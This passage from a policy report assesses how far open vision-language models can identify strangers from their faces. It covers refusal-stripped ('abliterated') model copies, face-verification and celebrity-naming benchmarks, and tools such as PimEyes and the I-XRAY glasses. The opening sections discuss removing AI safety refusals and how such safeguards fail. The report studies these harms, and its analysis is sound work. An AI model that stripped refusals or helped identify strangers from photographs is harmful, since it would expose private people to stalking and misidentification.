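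The totals are approximate because 10a Labs searched for telltale words and used GPT-5 to sort the results, so it will have missed some models and misclassified others. It also counted postings, and several postings can contain the same weights. People have publicly posted versions of popular open vision-language models with refusals suppressed, but 10a Labs didn't count them separately from language models that can't read images.

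Bengio and colleagues point out that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. The census weakens the point about skill, because it shows that users can download models that someone else has already modified. Although 61% of the producers had published only one such model, one model can supply many users. Bengio and colleagues also regard takedowns by hosting sites as a significant barrier for casual users. Takedowns are less effective, however, because each original has been repackaged 2.4 times on average and the copies sit in separate accounts.

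The point about incentive is harder to dismiss. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built around modified models, and the largest groups were general chatbots, cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs. Identifying people isn't among the main uses it describes. The census therefore shows that there is a large supply of modified models, but not that many people use them to identify others from their faces.

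A November 2025 update in the same series as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio et al., 2025) noted that people had fine-tuned many open models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a pilot study of how models respond to terrorist misuse, found almost no guardrails on abliterated open models.

### The missing measurement for faces

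Most of this evidence concerns written requests for harmful content. Searches of research preprints found no study that measures how often a model refuses to identify people before and after someone modifies its weights. The closest measurement is from Sun and colleagues, who report refusal rates for models as their developers released them. The gap may exist partly because most of the open models in that study rarely refused to identify people.

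An identification refusal is probably just as fragile. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal direction was similar across categories of harmful request, while the direction for harm varied more. If identification refusals use the same mechanism, a change that suppresses refusals in general would suppress them too, even if nobody intended it to.

Zong and colleagues found something similar when they added refusals. They trained a model on 500 safety images with every privacy-related example removed, and it still refused all the privacy-related images in their test. The model had apparently learned a general habit of refusing. This is convenient for a developer, but losing the habit would affect every category at once.

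Other findings suggest that the refusal to identify people could behave differently. "Who is this?" is a harmless question about most pictures, and its wording doesn't resemble a request for a weapon. The refusal depends on the model detecting a person in the picture and applying a rule about people. That rule may be narrower than a general reluctance to cause harm, so a change aimed at harmful text might not affect it. The rule might also be easier to lose by accident, because ordinary captions often name the people pictured, and training on them rewards the model for giving the names it is supposed to withhold.

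Results from text don't always carry over to images. When Zong and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on written safety examples, it stopped answering harmful text-only requests but answered 85% of the harmful requests about harmless pictures, compared with 87% before. Fine-tuning on text to remove refusals might likewise leave some image refusals in place.

The length of the answer also matters. Instructions for something dangerous can take pages, so a model with deeper safety training has many chances to stop partway. A name takes only two or three words, so the model may already have identified the person before it can stop.

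### Refusing and not knowing

Some identification refusals are phrased as ignorance. In an example from *FaceXBench*, GPT-4o was given a picture of an actress and four possible names, including the right one, and answered "I don't know who this person is." That could be a trained refusal or a real failure to recognize her.

Models may learn refusals based on a lack of knowledge and refusals based on safety in different ways. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) distinguishes the two and trains models to make each kind in turn. Models that learned the knowledge refusals first kept their general ability. Models that learned the safety refusals first still refused unsafe requests at a high rate, but their general ability and the accuracy of their answers fell substantially. The two kinds of refusal evidently affect each other, so if a developer trains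 a model to say that it can't recognise anyone, suppressing this response might also suppress the model's genuine admissions that it doesn't know.

InternVL3.5-14B misnamed most of the celebrities that Shahgir and colleagues showed it, and answered that it didn't know who was in two of four pictures of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. A change that stopped it from answering "I don't know" would produce more names, many of them wrong. The model would seem more capable without being any better at recognizing faces.

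Modification can also damage a model's ability to interpret images. Before further training, the narrowly trained model mentioned above described a skydiving scene unrelated to the image. This is a single example, and the narrow training wasn't meant to remove refusals. OpenAI's experiment shows that a skilled team can suppress refusals and keep general ability. The quality of amateur modifications probably varies more, and no published test shows how well any of them recognise faces.

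### What a study would need to measure

A useful study would give the same pictures to an open model that reliably refuses to identify people and to a modified copy of that model. The pictures would show well-known people, less well-known people who had given consent, and people who couldn't have appeared in the training data. The researchers would record both models' answers for each picture, not just their overall refusal rates. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) uses this kind of paired comparison to study how models refuse questions that an image can't answer. It also separates refusals that cite missing evidence from those that cite safety and those that give no reason.

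Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 pictures before modification and 50 afterwards, so its refusal rate falls from 90% to 5%. If the 850 new answers contain 100 correct names and 750 wrong ones, the change has exposed 100 people and mislabelled 750. Another model with the same refusal rates might get 700 right, so measuring the loss of protection requires comparing the answers to each picture before and after modification, as well as the refusal rates.

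Scoring needs a separate category for answers that make no sense, because researchers could otherwise count them as either success or failure. For questions about people's physical traits, *PrivMark* (2026) separates empty or garbled replies from refusals and counts even a hedged reply such as "likely male" as an answer. A study of identification would also have to count as an answer any reply that withholds the name but gives enough detail to find the person, such as a job title and an employer.

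*Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (2024) avoids exposing real people by using invented ones, and includes training in which a model learns to decline questions about the invented people. Because the researchers choose which identities a model learns, they know which names it could give and can tell a refusal from ignorance. However, their sample refusals mix the two, describing the model as "unable" to answer in some cases and "not permitted" to in others.

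The study would also need a second copy of the original model, fine-tuned for a similar amount of time on unrelated, harmless material. If that copy also stopped refusing, ordinary fine-tuning would be enough to explain the loss. A developer is best placed to run these tests because it may still have a version of the model from before the refusal training, which it can use to check which faces the model could already identify. It could publish the results without releasing the modified weights, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

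## How well do open models recognise faces?

Suppressing a model's refusals exposes only the abilities it already has, so the harm depends partly on how well it recognises faces. The open models researchers have tested are much worse than specialised face-recognition software at deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Some can name well-known people from memory, but their success varies widely between models and falls sharply for people who appear less often online.

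### Comparing two photographs

The October 2025 face verification benchmark by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tests 27 open models on six standard collections of face pairs. Each collection has 6,000 pairs, half showing the same person and half showing different people, so random guessing scores about 50%. One collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), draws on web photographs of 5,749 people. Two of the others test large age gaps, two test differences in head angle, and one compares frontal photographs.

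For comparison, the researchers ran two networks that only compare faces, one trained on photographs of real people and the other on artificial faces. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on LFW, on a collection with 30-year age gaps, and on average across all six collections.

| Model | LFW | 30-year age gaps | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.28 | 66.03 | 81.10 |
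| Valley2 | 92.93 | 60.75 | 78.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.48 | 59.07 | 76.60 |
| FaceLLM-8B | 90.65 | 53.38 | 73.99 |
| InternVL3-38B | 90.10 | 55.72 | 72.55 |
| InternVL3-8B | 87.92 | 52.27 | 72.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 79.32 | 59.07 | 70.29 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 50.55 | 48.20 | 49.92 |
| Specialised network, artificial faces | 98.27 | 90.40 | 92.81 |
| Specialised network, real faces | 99.83 | 98.28 | 97.31 |

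On LFW, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 93% and made about 403 mistakes, while the better specialised network scored 99.8% and made 10. With 30-year age gaps, Qwen2-VL-7B made about 2,040 mistakes and the specialised network about 100. Even the network trained only on artificial faces beat every open vision-language model on all six collections.

Larger models were not reliably better. InternVL3 averaged 62% with 1 billion parameters and 72% with 8 billion, but the 38-billion version scored less than half a percentage point higher than the 8-billion one. Qwen2.5-VL did worse with 32 billion parameters than with 7 billion. Newer models were not reliably better either, since Qwen2-VL-7B beat the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all six collections.

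FaceLLM-8B, a version of InternVL3 fine-tuned to understand faces, scored about three points higher than InternVL3-8B on LFW and two points higher on average. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel take this as a sign that training on specialised data can improve the models further, but FaceLLM was still 23 points behind the better specialised network.

### What a score of 50% can hide

An older open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored 50.00% on all six collections. Half of the pairs in each collection match, so a model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" gets this score. LLaVA almost certainly gave the same answer for every pair.

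Llama-3.2-11B's scores ranged from 48% to 52%, so its answers must have varied, but they were no more accurate than random guessing. Refusals could produce a similar result, because a model that refuses every question scores 50% if the scoring software counts a refusal as a "no", though it scores zero if refusals count as wrong answers. The benchmark gives only accuracy, so Llama's score doesn't show whether the model was unable to compare faces or declined to. Researchers could distinguish the two by publishing how often each model answered "yes", "no" or something else.

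A later study from the same institute had a similar problem with missing answers. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, asked nine open models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two face images were to show the same person. One model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, produced only two different ratings across the whole test, so the researchers excluded it from their analysis. On one collection, usable results ranged from 7,200 to 9,990 out of 10,000, depending on the model. The researchers don't report how many of the missing results were refusals.

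### Choosing how strict to be

With a yes-or-no question, the model determines how similar two faces must be to count as a match. If the model rates their similarity instead, the user can set a threshold and treat every pair above it as a match. Lowering the threshold catches more true matches but also accepts more pairs of different people.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold for accepting a match reduces false matches and increases false non-matches. The equal error rate is the value of the two rates at the threshold where they are equal, and is a convenient single figure for comparing systems.

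Öztürk and colleagues used two collections of face images. The first, IJB-C, contains photographs and video frames of 3,531 people, grouped into sets of about 20 images of the same person. To compare two sets, they had the model rate every image in one set against every image in the other, then averaged the ratings. The second, Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), has balanced groups of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces and far fewer images per person, 3.6 on average.

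| Model | Equal error rate on IJB-C | Equal error rate on RFW |
|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.13% | 29.46% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.54% | 34.39% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.43% | 34.98% |
| Idefics3-8B | 11.21% | 35.08% |
| Valley2 | 16.17% | 39.67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.89% | 43.14% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 30.89% | 49.18% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.69% | 50.35% |

Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%, so the two weakest models did little more than guess on the RFW images. The researchers attribute the difference between the collections to the number of images, because averaging many ratings cancels some errors. The RFW images were good enough to use. In the 2025 benchmark, the better specialised network got 98.4% of RFW pairs right, while no open vision-language model averaged above 70%.

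The RFW results are therefore a better guide than the IJB-C results for someone with a single snapshot of a stranger, because IJB-C is closer to having an album or a video of each person.

FaceLLM had the lowest equal error rate on both collections, although it ranked below several general models in the yes-or-no test. This may be because the models' ratings contain more information than their yes-or-no answers, or because FaceLLM benefits more from averaging. The fairness study did not include InternVL3-8B, the model FaceLLM is based on, so it doesn't show how much of FaceLLM's lead is due to the face training.

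Performance fell quickly when Öztürk and colleagues set stricter thresholds. On IJB-C, FaceLLM recognised 98% of true matches at a false match rate of 10%, 72% at 1%, and 24% at 0.1%. Some models' ratings were too coarse for any threshold to achieve a false match rate of 0.1%. On RFW, FaceLLM recognised only 1.4% of true matches at a false match rate of 1%.

### Differences between groups

On RFW, all eight models had their highest equal error rate for African faces. FaceLLM's was 35% for African faces and 21% for Asian faces, and Qwen2-VL-7B's was 40% and 24%. Each group in RFW has 6,000 pairs, so gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

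The 2025 benchmark also used RFW, but with the yes-or-no question. Seven of the eight vision-language models in that comparison did worst on African faces, and all eight did best on Caucasian faces. Qwen2-VL-7B answered 77% of the questions about Caucasian faces correctly, 66% of those about Asian faces and 60% of those about African faces. Yet in the rating test, the same model did better on Asian faces than on Caucasian ones.

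The two studies measure errors differently, which may explain part of this reversal. In a yes-or-no test, the model applies its own standard of similarity to everyone. Each group's equal error rate uses a separate threshold, so it shows how well the model could do if the user adjusted the threshold by group. A real user would probably apply one threshold to everyone, which would produce more false matches in a group whose members the model rates as more similar to each other.

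Öztürk and colleagues also measured this effect on RFW, using one threshold for all groups. FaceLLM's false match rate was 4.8 times as high for the group with the highest rate as for the group with the lowest. The gap was 48 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 61% and 13%. A user who trusted FaceLLM's matches would therefore misidentify or wrongly accuse people from one group far more often than people from another.

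On IJB-C, by contrast, five of the eight models had their highest equal error rate for Caucasian faces, whereas studies of specialised systems have often found the worst results for people with darker skin. Most of the gaps were small. FaceLLM's rates, for example, ranged from 4.0% to 5.5%. The sample included about 5,000 comparisons within the Caucasian group but only 670 to 800 within each of the others, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

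The gap between women and men on IJB-C was smaller than the gaps between ethnic groups. Seven of the eight models had a higher equal error rate for women, but the gap was never more than four points. RFW doesn't record gender, so the study can't show whether the gap would grow with fewer images per person.

Measures of fairness mean little without accuracy figures, because a model that performs badly for everyone can appear fair. Ovis1.5 had the most even false match rates on RFW, but its overall error rate was 49%, barely better than guessing.

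### One face against 10,000 strangers

Suppose someone asks Valley2 to compare pictures of an unknown woman with pictures of 10,000 other people, using the threshold that gives the model's equal error rate on IJB-C. At that threshold, Valley2 wrongly matches 16.17% of pairs of different people, so the search would produce about 1,617 false matches.

If the woman's pictures were also in the collection, the model would include her among the matches about 84% of the time. But she would be one match among more than 1,600, and the user could not tell which one was right. The user could set a stricter threshold, but would then be more likely to miss her. The table uses Valley2's IJB-C results.

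| False match rate | Expected false matches among 10,000 strangers | Chance of matching the right person |
|---|---|---|
| 16.17% | 1,617 | 83.8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 75.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 43.3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 20.5% |

These figures assume about 20 images of each person. At Valley2's equal error rate on RFW, the same search would produce about 3,970 false matches. FaceLLM, the most accurate model in the study, would produce about 510 at its IJB-C rate and about 2,950 at its RFW rate.

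A specialised system would do far better. The more accurate of the two specialised networks in the 2025 benchmark made 10 mistakes on the 6,000 LFW pairs, of which 3,000 showed different people. Even if all 10 were false matches, its false match rate would be 0.33%, or about 33 false matches among 10,000 strangers.

LFW is easier than IJB-C in some ways, so comparing 33 with 1,617 exaggerates the difference. A fairer comparison uses LFW for both systems. Valley2 made about 424 mistakes on LFW. The split between false matches and false non-matches is unknown, but if it were even for both systems, the search would produce about 707 false matches with Valley2 and 17 with the specialised network, which is still a difference of about 42 times.

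The difference in computing time is also large. Öztürk and colleagues needed about 20 days on an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre processor, to run each model on 10,000 comparisons from IJB-C, or almost three minutes per comparison. Each comparison involved roughly 400 pairs of images if both sets were of average size, so a single pair took about 0.4 seconds. At that rate, comparing one photograph with 10,000 others would take a little over an hour, and the user would have to repeat the whole process for each new face.

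Specialised systems avoid this repetition. They convert each photograph into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, so that photographs of the same person have similar lists. They process the 10,000 photographs once and store the embeddings. For a new face, they make one more embedding and compare it with the stored ones. With 512 numbers per face, a common size, the comparison takes about 5 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second.

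At 0.4 seconds per pair, a search of NIST's mugshot gallery with a vision-language model would take about four months on one such processor. The models are more practical for checking a few photographs, where speed matters less and the user can review each answer.

### Familiar faces are easier to compare

Some of the standard collections contain mostly famous people, which may inflate the scores of vision-language models. The table gives five models' results on the four-choice test by Shahgir and colleagues described earlier. That test compared celebrities a model could name with artificial faces. Random guessing would score 25%.

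| Model | Known faces | Unknown faces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 84.2% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.9% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.8% | 32.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.4% | 36.5% |

All five models did worse on unknown faces. The gap was largest for the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, at 36 points. Larger Qwen models did better on unknown faces, so size appears to help with this task within the family, although it didn't reliably help in the 2025 benchmark. The pictures all showed East Asian men, because the models recognised celebrities from this group more consistently than those from other groups, such as African men, so the results may not apply to other faces.

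The models' internal representations also contained more information about the faces than their answers showed. Shahgir and colleagues compared these representations directly, without asking for an answer in words. For Qwen3-VL-2B, this method found the right unknown face 71% of the time, 30 percentage points more often than the model's answers did.

Fine-tuning can make some of this information usable, even when the training contains no faces. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-2B to match abstract squiggles, its accuracy on unknown faces rose from 41% to 60%. Gemma 3 4B improved less, from 32% to 39%. An unmodified model's benchmark scores can therefore understate what it could do after further training. The improved scores are still for choosing between four faces, which is much easier than searching through thousands.

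### Choosing a name from a list

Researchers often test whether a model can name people in photographs by giving it a list of candidates. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) tested three publicly available pairs of image and text encoders this way. They used each pair to choose the best-fitting name for photographs of celebrities, with 500 names to choose from. CLIP was right 88.7% of the time, MetaCLIP 70.1% and SigLIP 47.0%, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

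This was a closed-set test, meaning that the right name was always on the list, so the encoder was never tested on people outside it. If shown a picture of the nurse from the earlier example, it would still choose one of the 500 celebrities, because the test allows no other answer.

In an open-set test, the pictured person may not be on the list, so the system must also decide when to give no name. Rubab and colleagues put only half of the test celebrities on the list. They set a minimum score for accepting a name, then counted how many listed people the system named correctly and how many unlisted people it wrongly named.

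| Encoder | Correct, closed-set | Correct, with 1% of unlisted people accepted | Correct, with 10% of unlisted people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 88.7% | 55.5% | 83.7% |
| MetaCLIP | 70.1% | 35.5% | 64.9% |
| SigLIP | 47.0% | 21.0% | 39.8% |

CLIP's result at the strict setting is imprecise, varying by about 13 points depending on how the celebrities were divided. But the fall from 88.7% is large enough to show that choosing the best name is much easier than determining whether any of the names is right.

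The share of wrong names depends on how many of the pictured people are on the list. Suppose a user submits 1,000 photographs, 50 of people on the list and 950 of strangers. At the strict setting, CLIP would name about 28 of the 50 correctly and give names to about 10 strangers. At the looser setting, it would name about 42 correctly but give names to 95 strangers, so most of the names would be wrong. Celebrities would make up far less than 5% of the people in ordinary street photographs, so a larger share of the names would be wrong.

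Longer lists of candidates also make naming harder. Rubab and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 500 to 4,000 by adding other celebrities and invented names. One system's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.5%, and CLIP's declined in parallel. A chatbot has no list to choose from, so CLIP's 88.7% is not an estimate of how often an open chatbot would name a celebrity.

The system that fell to 49.5% combined a specialised face network with CLIP. Rubab and colleagues found a way to convert the specialised network's embeddings so that they could be compared with CLIP's names. The best combination chose the right name out of 500 in 63% of cases, using only the embedding of a face. Someone who stole an organisation's unnamed face embeddings could therefore still identify well-known people. The combination adds little risk for people CLIP did not learn about in training, because it relies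 on CLIP for the names.

### How naming depends on fame

Rubab and colleagues also tested CLIP on LFW to see how its ability to name people depends on their presence online. They grouped people by how many photographs of them are in LFW, as a rough measure of how often each person appears on the web.

| Photographs of the person in LFW | CLIP's top choice was correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% |
| 2–3 | 28.7% |
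| 4–10 | 39.4% |
| 11–50 | 51.3% |
| More than 50 | 87.1% |

CLIP was more than five times as likely to name the most-photographed people in LFW as those with a single photograph. Somebody with one photograph in LFW may have many more on the web that CLIP was trained on, so the 16% rate for this group is probably too high for people with almost no public presence. It does show that CLIP can name people other than the most famous.

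Training data help explain this gradient. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) audited CommonPool, a large collection of images and captions from the web, by searching the captions and the text inside images for the names of about 48,000 living public figures. It found 45,829 of them in about 113,000 samples, or roughly two and a half per person. Donald Trump's name appeared far more often than any other, and most of the samples named people from the United States or the United Kingdom.

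A name in a caption doesn't always belong to a person in the picture, so there are probably fewer useful examples than captions with names. Even so, the data will include many pictures of a few politicians and entertainers and few of most other public figures. In experiments by Hintersdorf and colleagues, models recognised more people when they had been trained on more captioned pictures of them. This suggests that a model may easily name a well-known actor in Britain but not an equally well-known one in a country with fewer English captions.

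### Producing a name without a list

Open chatbots vary widely in how well they name people unaided. In Shahgir and colleagues' test, InternVL3.5-14B correctly named the person in nine of the 84 pictures, and it reliably named only Barack Obama and Donald Trump.

The comparison covers 14 East Asian celebrities. The researchers used an image generator to produce four new pictures of each celebrity from a single photograph, and counted a celebrity as recognised if the model identified them in at least one of the four. Some of the failures could reflect imperfect likenesses, but other open models recognised many of the same people.

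| Model | Celebrities recognised out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 11 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0 |

Counting a celebrity as recognised if the model names them correctly in at least one of four pictures is generous, especially because seven of the 14 celebrities belong to the same band, BTS. A model that recognised the band but guessed at random among its members for each picture would have a 46% chance of getting credit for each one. Such guessing can't explain all the results, since Qwen3-VL-8B also recognised five of the seven people outside the band. InternVL3.5's failure is harder to attribute to the test, because the model got none of the 56 pictures right.

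As with verification, the larger models weren't reliably better. Gemma 3 12B recognised fewer of the celebrities than the 4B version. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of cases in which larger vision-language models do worse than smaller ones, found a similar result on 340 celebrity questions from the MME test suite. A model with 14 billion weights scored 7.4 percentage points lower than one with 8 billion, or 25 fewer correct answers. The 38-billion model scored 1.8 points lower than the 8-billion model, a difference of six questions that could easily be chance.

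These results mean that a test of one model in a family is a poor guide to whether the others can name people, so anyone who wants to know about a particular open model has to test it. They don't show that increasing a model's size makes it worse at recognising faces, because developers may use different training data or refusal training at different sizes.

*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* provides some evidence on models released in 2026, although its questions cover landmarks, artworks and other things as well as people. Qwen3.5-9B named the subject correctly 42% of the time on ViQuAE, a collection of questions about pictures, and 21% of the time on WorldVQA, which includes rarer subjects. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 37% and 18%. Accuracy on faces alone may differ considerably, but the results show that current small open models still fail to recognise most of the subjects in such tests.

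Visible clues greatly improved accuracy. On WorldVQA, Qwen3.5-9B was right 30% of the time when the picture contained a distinctive detail that pointed to the answer, and 16% of the time when it didn't. On questions that four open models sometimes answered correctly, adding such a clue to their reasoning raised accuracy by 13 percentage points, while adding a general description raised it by two. If the same is true for pictures of people, a model may fail to name an actor from a close-up of his face but succeed when the picture also shows a costume from one of his films.

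The same model may also give different answers to the same question. Qwen3.5-9B had eight attempts at each of 2,264 pictures from two collections, and recognised the subject every time in only 693 of them. For many others, it was right on some attempts, so testing each picture once can miss names the model would give on another attempt. A user who asks repeatedly may eventually see the right name, but will also see wrong ones and may not know which to believe.

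The researchers then trained the model to look for distinctive details. The number of pictures it recognised in all eight attempts rose to 794, and its accuracy on WorldVQA rose from 20.5% to 22.3%. The researchers had excluded every subject in the test from the training data, so the model improved by making better use of information it had already learned. They warn that such training could also make it easier to identify people in images.

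## What other tools identify strangers, and what does an open model add to them?

Someone who wants to identify a stranger from a photograph would rarely start with an open vision-language model, because these models compare faces poorly and mostly name famous people. Anyone can instead download a face-recognition network or pay for a face search site such as PimEyes, and police can use Clearview AI. These tools differ mainly in which photographs they search.

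### Face recognition without a language model

Researchers have published face-recognition networks for years, and anyone can run one on their own computer without opening an account. The network turns each face into an embedding and compares the embeddings, but the user has to supply the photographs. A user could check the nurse's picture against every portrait on her clinic's staff page in seconds, but they would first need to know where she works.

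Independent evidence of accuracy is strongest for these networks, because researchers can test them on public collections. In the 2025 benchmark described earlier, the better specialised network was almost always right about whether two web photographs showed the same person. But searching billions of images is much harder than comparing pairs. If a network wrongly matched one in a million pairs of different people, a search of 30 billion images would produce about 30,000 false matches. Showing only the closest matches doesn't help if the person isn't in the collection.

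Clearview AI claimed to hold 30 billion images in 2023. Its founder, Hoan Ton-That, was not an expert in face recognition when he began building the service around 2017, and he relied on methods from published academic research. According to Understanding AI, the company gathered its images by scraping a wide range of websites. One early source was the payment app Venmo, which then showed a public feed of payments with users' photographs. Clearview loaded the feed repeatedly to collect a large set of names and faces. Venmo closed the feed in 2021, and many other sites have since restricted scraping, so a newcomer would find it harder to build a collection as large as Clearview's.

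A Clearview search returns other photographs of the same person with the source of each, which often leads to a name. Since a legal settlement in 2022, only law enforcement can use it in the United States. Understanding AI called the technology "uncannily accurate" but gave no error rates. A laboratory test of the algorithm alone couldn't supply them, because search results also depend on whose photographs are in the collection.

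PimEyes, run from Tbilisi, Georgia, offers a similar service to the public. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, says it scrapes images from the internet to identify people for a fee. A basic subscription costs about $30 a month, according to Reason's *Glasses Equipped with Facial Recognition Are in Our Future*, which also cites a New York Times review that found the site alarmingly accurate. A reporter's trial can show that a tool often works, but it doesn't measure how often the tool returns the wrong person or misses someone whose pictures are online.

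People have reportedly used PimEyes to stalk women and girls (Henkel and Kremer, 2024, *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?*). The company has blocked access from 27 countries, including Iran, China and Russia, because it feared that governments would use the tool to find dissidents. People can ask PimEyes to leave them out of its results, though privacy experts doubt that anyone can remove themselves completely.

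The nurse's exposure therefore depends on which photos of her are online. If her clinic has posted a portrait with her name, PimEyes may match it to a snapshot of her at the bus stop, even though she is far too obscure for a vision-language model to name from memory. If no photo of her is online, PimEyes can't identify her either.

### What the I-XRAY glasses demonstrated

In September 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, posted a video of a system they called I-XRAY. They had connected Meta's camera glasses to a language model, public databases and PimEyes. The system gave the wearer a stranger's name and sometimes a phone number, a home address and the names of relatives.

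In one scene, Ardayfio greeted a woman at a station by name and suggested they had met through a local foundation. She believed him. The Star's *Two students created face recognition glasses. It wasn't hard* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes another encounter, with a man waiting for a train near Harvard Square. He noticed the thick frames but didn't realise they were camera glasses or that the small white light meant they were recording.

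Face search took a face the students knew nothing about and found web pages with pictures of the same person, which no language model could have done. Ardayfio told NBC10 Boston that the AI step came after the system had the URLs of those pages. The language model then combined the information from different sources. The home addresses came from people-search databases, which already existed and could be searched with only a name.

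A person could have done the language model's part by opening the pages and reading them, but the model made this fast enough to use during a conversation. As far as the published accounts show, the model worked on text from the search results rather than on the stranger's face, so a refusal to identify people from their faces would not have interrupted it.

The students wrote the code in four days and spent a month deciding whether to publish the video. They told 404 Media, in *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*, that they would not release the code. The video doesn't show how reliable the system was. Henkel and Kremer give no success rate, and a short video can leave out strangers the system missed or misidentified.

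Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have 'irreversible consequences'* reports that PimEyes objected to the project and that its director said the company had banned the students' accounts. The ban came only after the video had made the project famous, and someone who used the site quietly might never attract attention. Still, PimEyes could cut the students off because every search went through its computers.

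### Smart glasses in late 2026

Far more people now own camera glasses than in 2024. The company that makes Meta's glasses sold 7 million pairs in 2025, up from 2 million in 2023 and 2024 combined, according to Tom's Guide's *What was missing from Meta Connect 2026?* (2026). As of November 2026, neither Meta nor Google offers built-in face recognition on its glasses, though Meta has come close to doing so.

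Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition feature in 2021. In February 2026, the New York Times reported that the company was developing a new face recognition feature, Name Tag, for its glasses. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* summarises an internal document that proposed introducing Name Tag at a conference for blind people before offering it to everyone. Blind users have a strong case for such a feature, because sighted people recognise acquaintances without help.

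In June, the magazine WIRED found much of the software for this feature in the glasses' companion app, which people had installed on more than 50 million phones. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* describes three models inside the app: one to detect faces, one to crop them and one to convert them into biometric signatures. The app would have compared the signatures with a database on the user's phone and stored the faces it didn't recognise for later processing. Meta removed nearly all of this code the day after WIRED's report. It called the feature "purely exploratory" and said it had made no final decision.

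Meta declined to tell WIRED whether it had already created the database of face profiles. The glasses could name strangers if that database were filled from social media profiles. If it held only people the wearer had already met and labelled, they would work much like Google Photos, which recognises faces only within a user's own library. Meta has denied building a central face recognition database.

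Google is stricter. Its glasses, announced in November, go on sale on 10 December. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini-Powered Smartglasses With Strict Privacy Features To Stop Misuse* (2026) reports that the wearer's phone redacts bystanders' faces before Google's Gemini model processes the picture. Google also forbids apps for the glasses from recognising faces or identifying bystanders.

It is unclear how Google will enforce that ban. Biometric Update's *Google's AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections* examined the company's developer documentation and found no general control that would stop an app with camera permission from analysing faces. The documentation also doesn't establish that the redaction covers other companies' apps. These gaps don't prove that a face recognition app would work on the glasses. But the ordinary photographs and videos that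 the glasses save contain unaltered faces, and the wearer can upload them to a face search site as easily as pictures from a phone.

Owners of Meta's glasses have removed one safeguard, the recording light. Tom's Guide describes a cottage industry of people who disabled it for a fee, so that bystanders wouldn't know when the wearer was filming. Meta then updated the glasses' software to stop recording if someone blocks or disables the light. It could do this because, unlike the developer of an open-weight model, it still controls the software on products it has sold.

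Governments are also interested in such glasses, both as users and as regulators. The US Department of Homeland Security has proposed spending $7.5 million on glasses that could let immigration officers identify people in real time, and ten Democratic senators have demanded that it drop the plan. The European Data Protection Board recommended in October that camera glasses obscure bystanders' identities. The same month, two US senators asked Meta whether its glasses blur faces before certain AI features use the images, as Engadget's *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (2026) reports.

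I-XRAY used Meta's glasses as a camera that people didn't notice and did the face recognition elsewhere, without relying on any Meta feature for it. A ban on built-in face recognition makes the practice less convenient and probably much rarer, but the students' method would still be possible with any inconspicuous camera.

### What an open model contributes

A face search site compares only faces, while a vision-language model can also use other clues in the picture, such as the name of a clinic on a nurse's tunic.

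Such a clue can make face recognition much more reliable by reducing the number of people to consider, even though the vision-language model has not recognised anyone. The earlier estimate for the better specialised network was at most about 33 false matches among 10,000 strangers. If the tunic narrows the possibilities to the 30 staff of one clinic, the expected number of false matches falls to at most about 0.1.

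Vision-language models can also link scattered records, as the best open models did in the MultiPriv tests. Those tests used invented people whose details matched perfectly. Real records contain old addresses, misspellings and other people with the same name, and face search adds pictures of lookalikes. If a model uses one page about the wrong person, it may write a convincing profile that mixes details about two people, which could lead the user to the wrong person's home.

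Once the user has a name, summarising online information about that person requires no vision. A text-only model can do it, and so can a closed one, unless its provider separately prohibits compiling profiles. Much of the labour that language models save comes at this stage. The identification refusal covers the earlier step of naming someone from their face in a picture, so removing it from an open model would not change the model's ability to summarise.

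The most distinctive thing an open model adds is privacy for its user. PimEyes and the providers of closed models can record which user uploaded which face. A model running on the user's own computer leaves no such record with any company. A stalker could use it to read badges, compare a few photographs or organise material he has already saved without anyone else knowing.

But the model can't find a stranger's other photographs on its own. The user has to send the face to a search service, which can keep a record, or collect the photographs himself. If he collects them, a downloaded face-recognition network will compare them just as privately and far more accurately. The model therefore adds secrecy mainly for reading context and linking records.

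### Teaching a model to recognise private people

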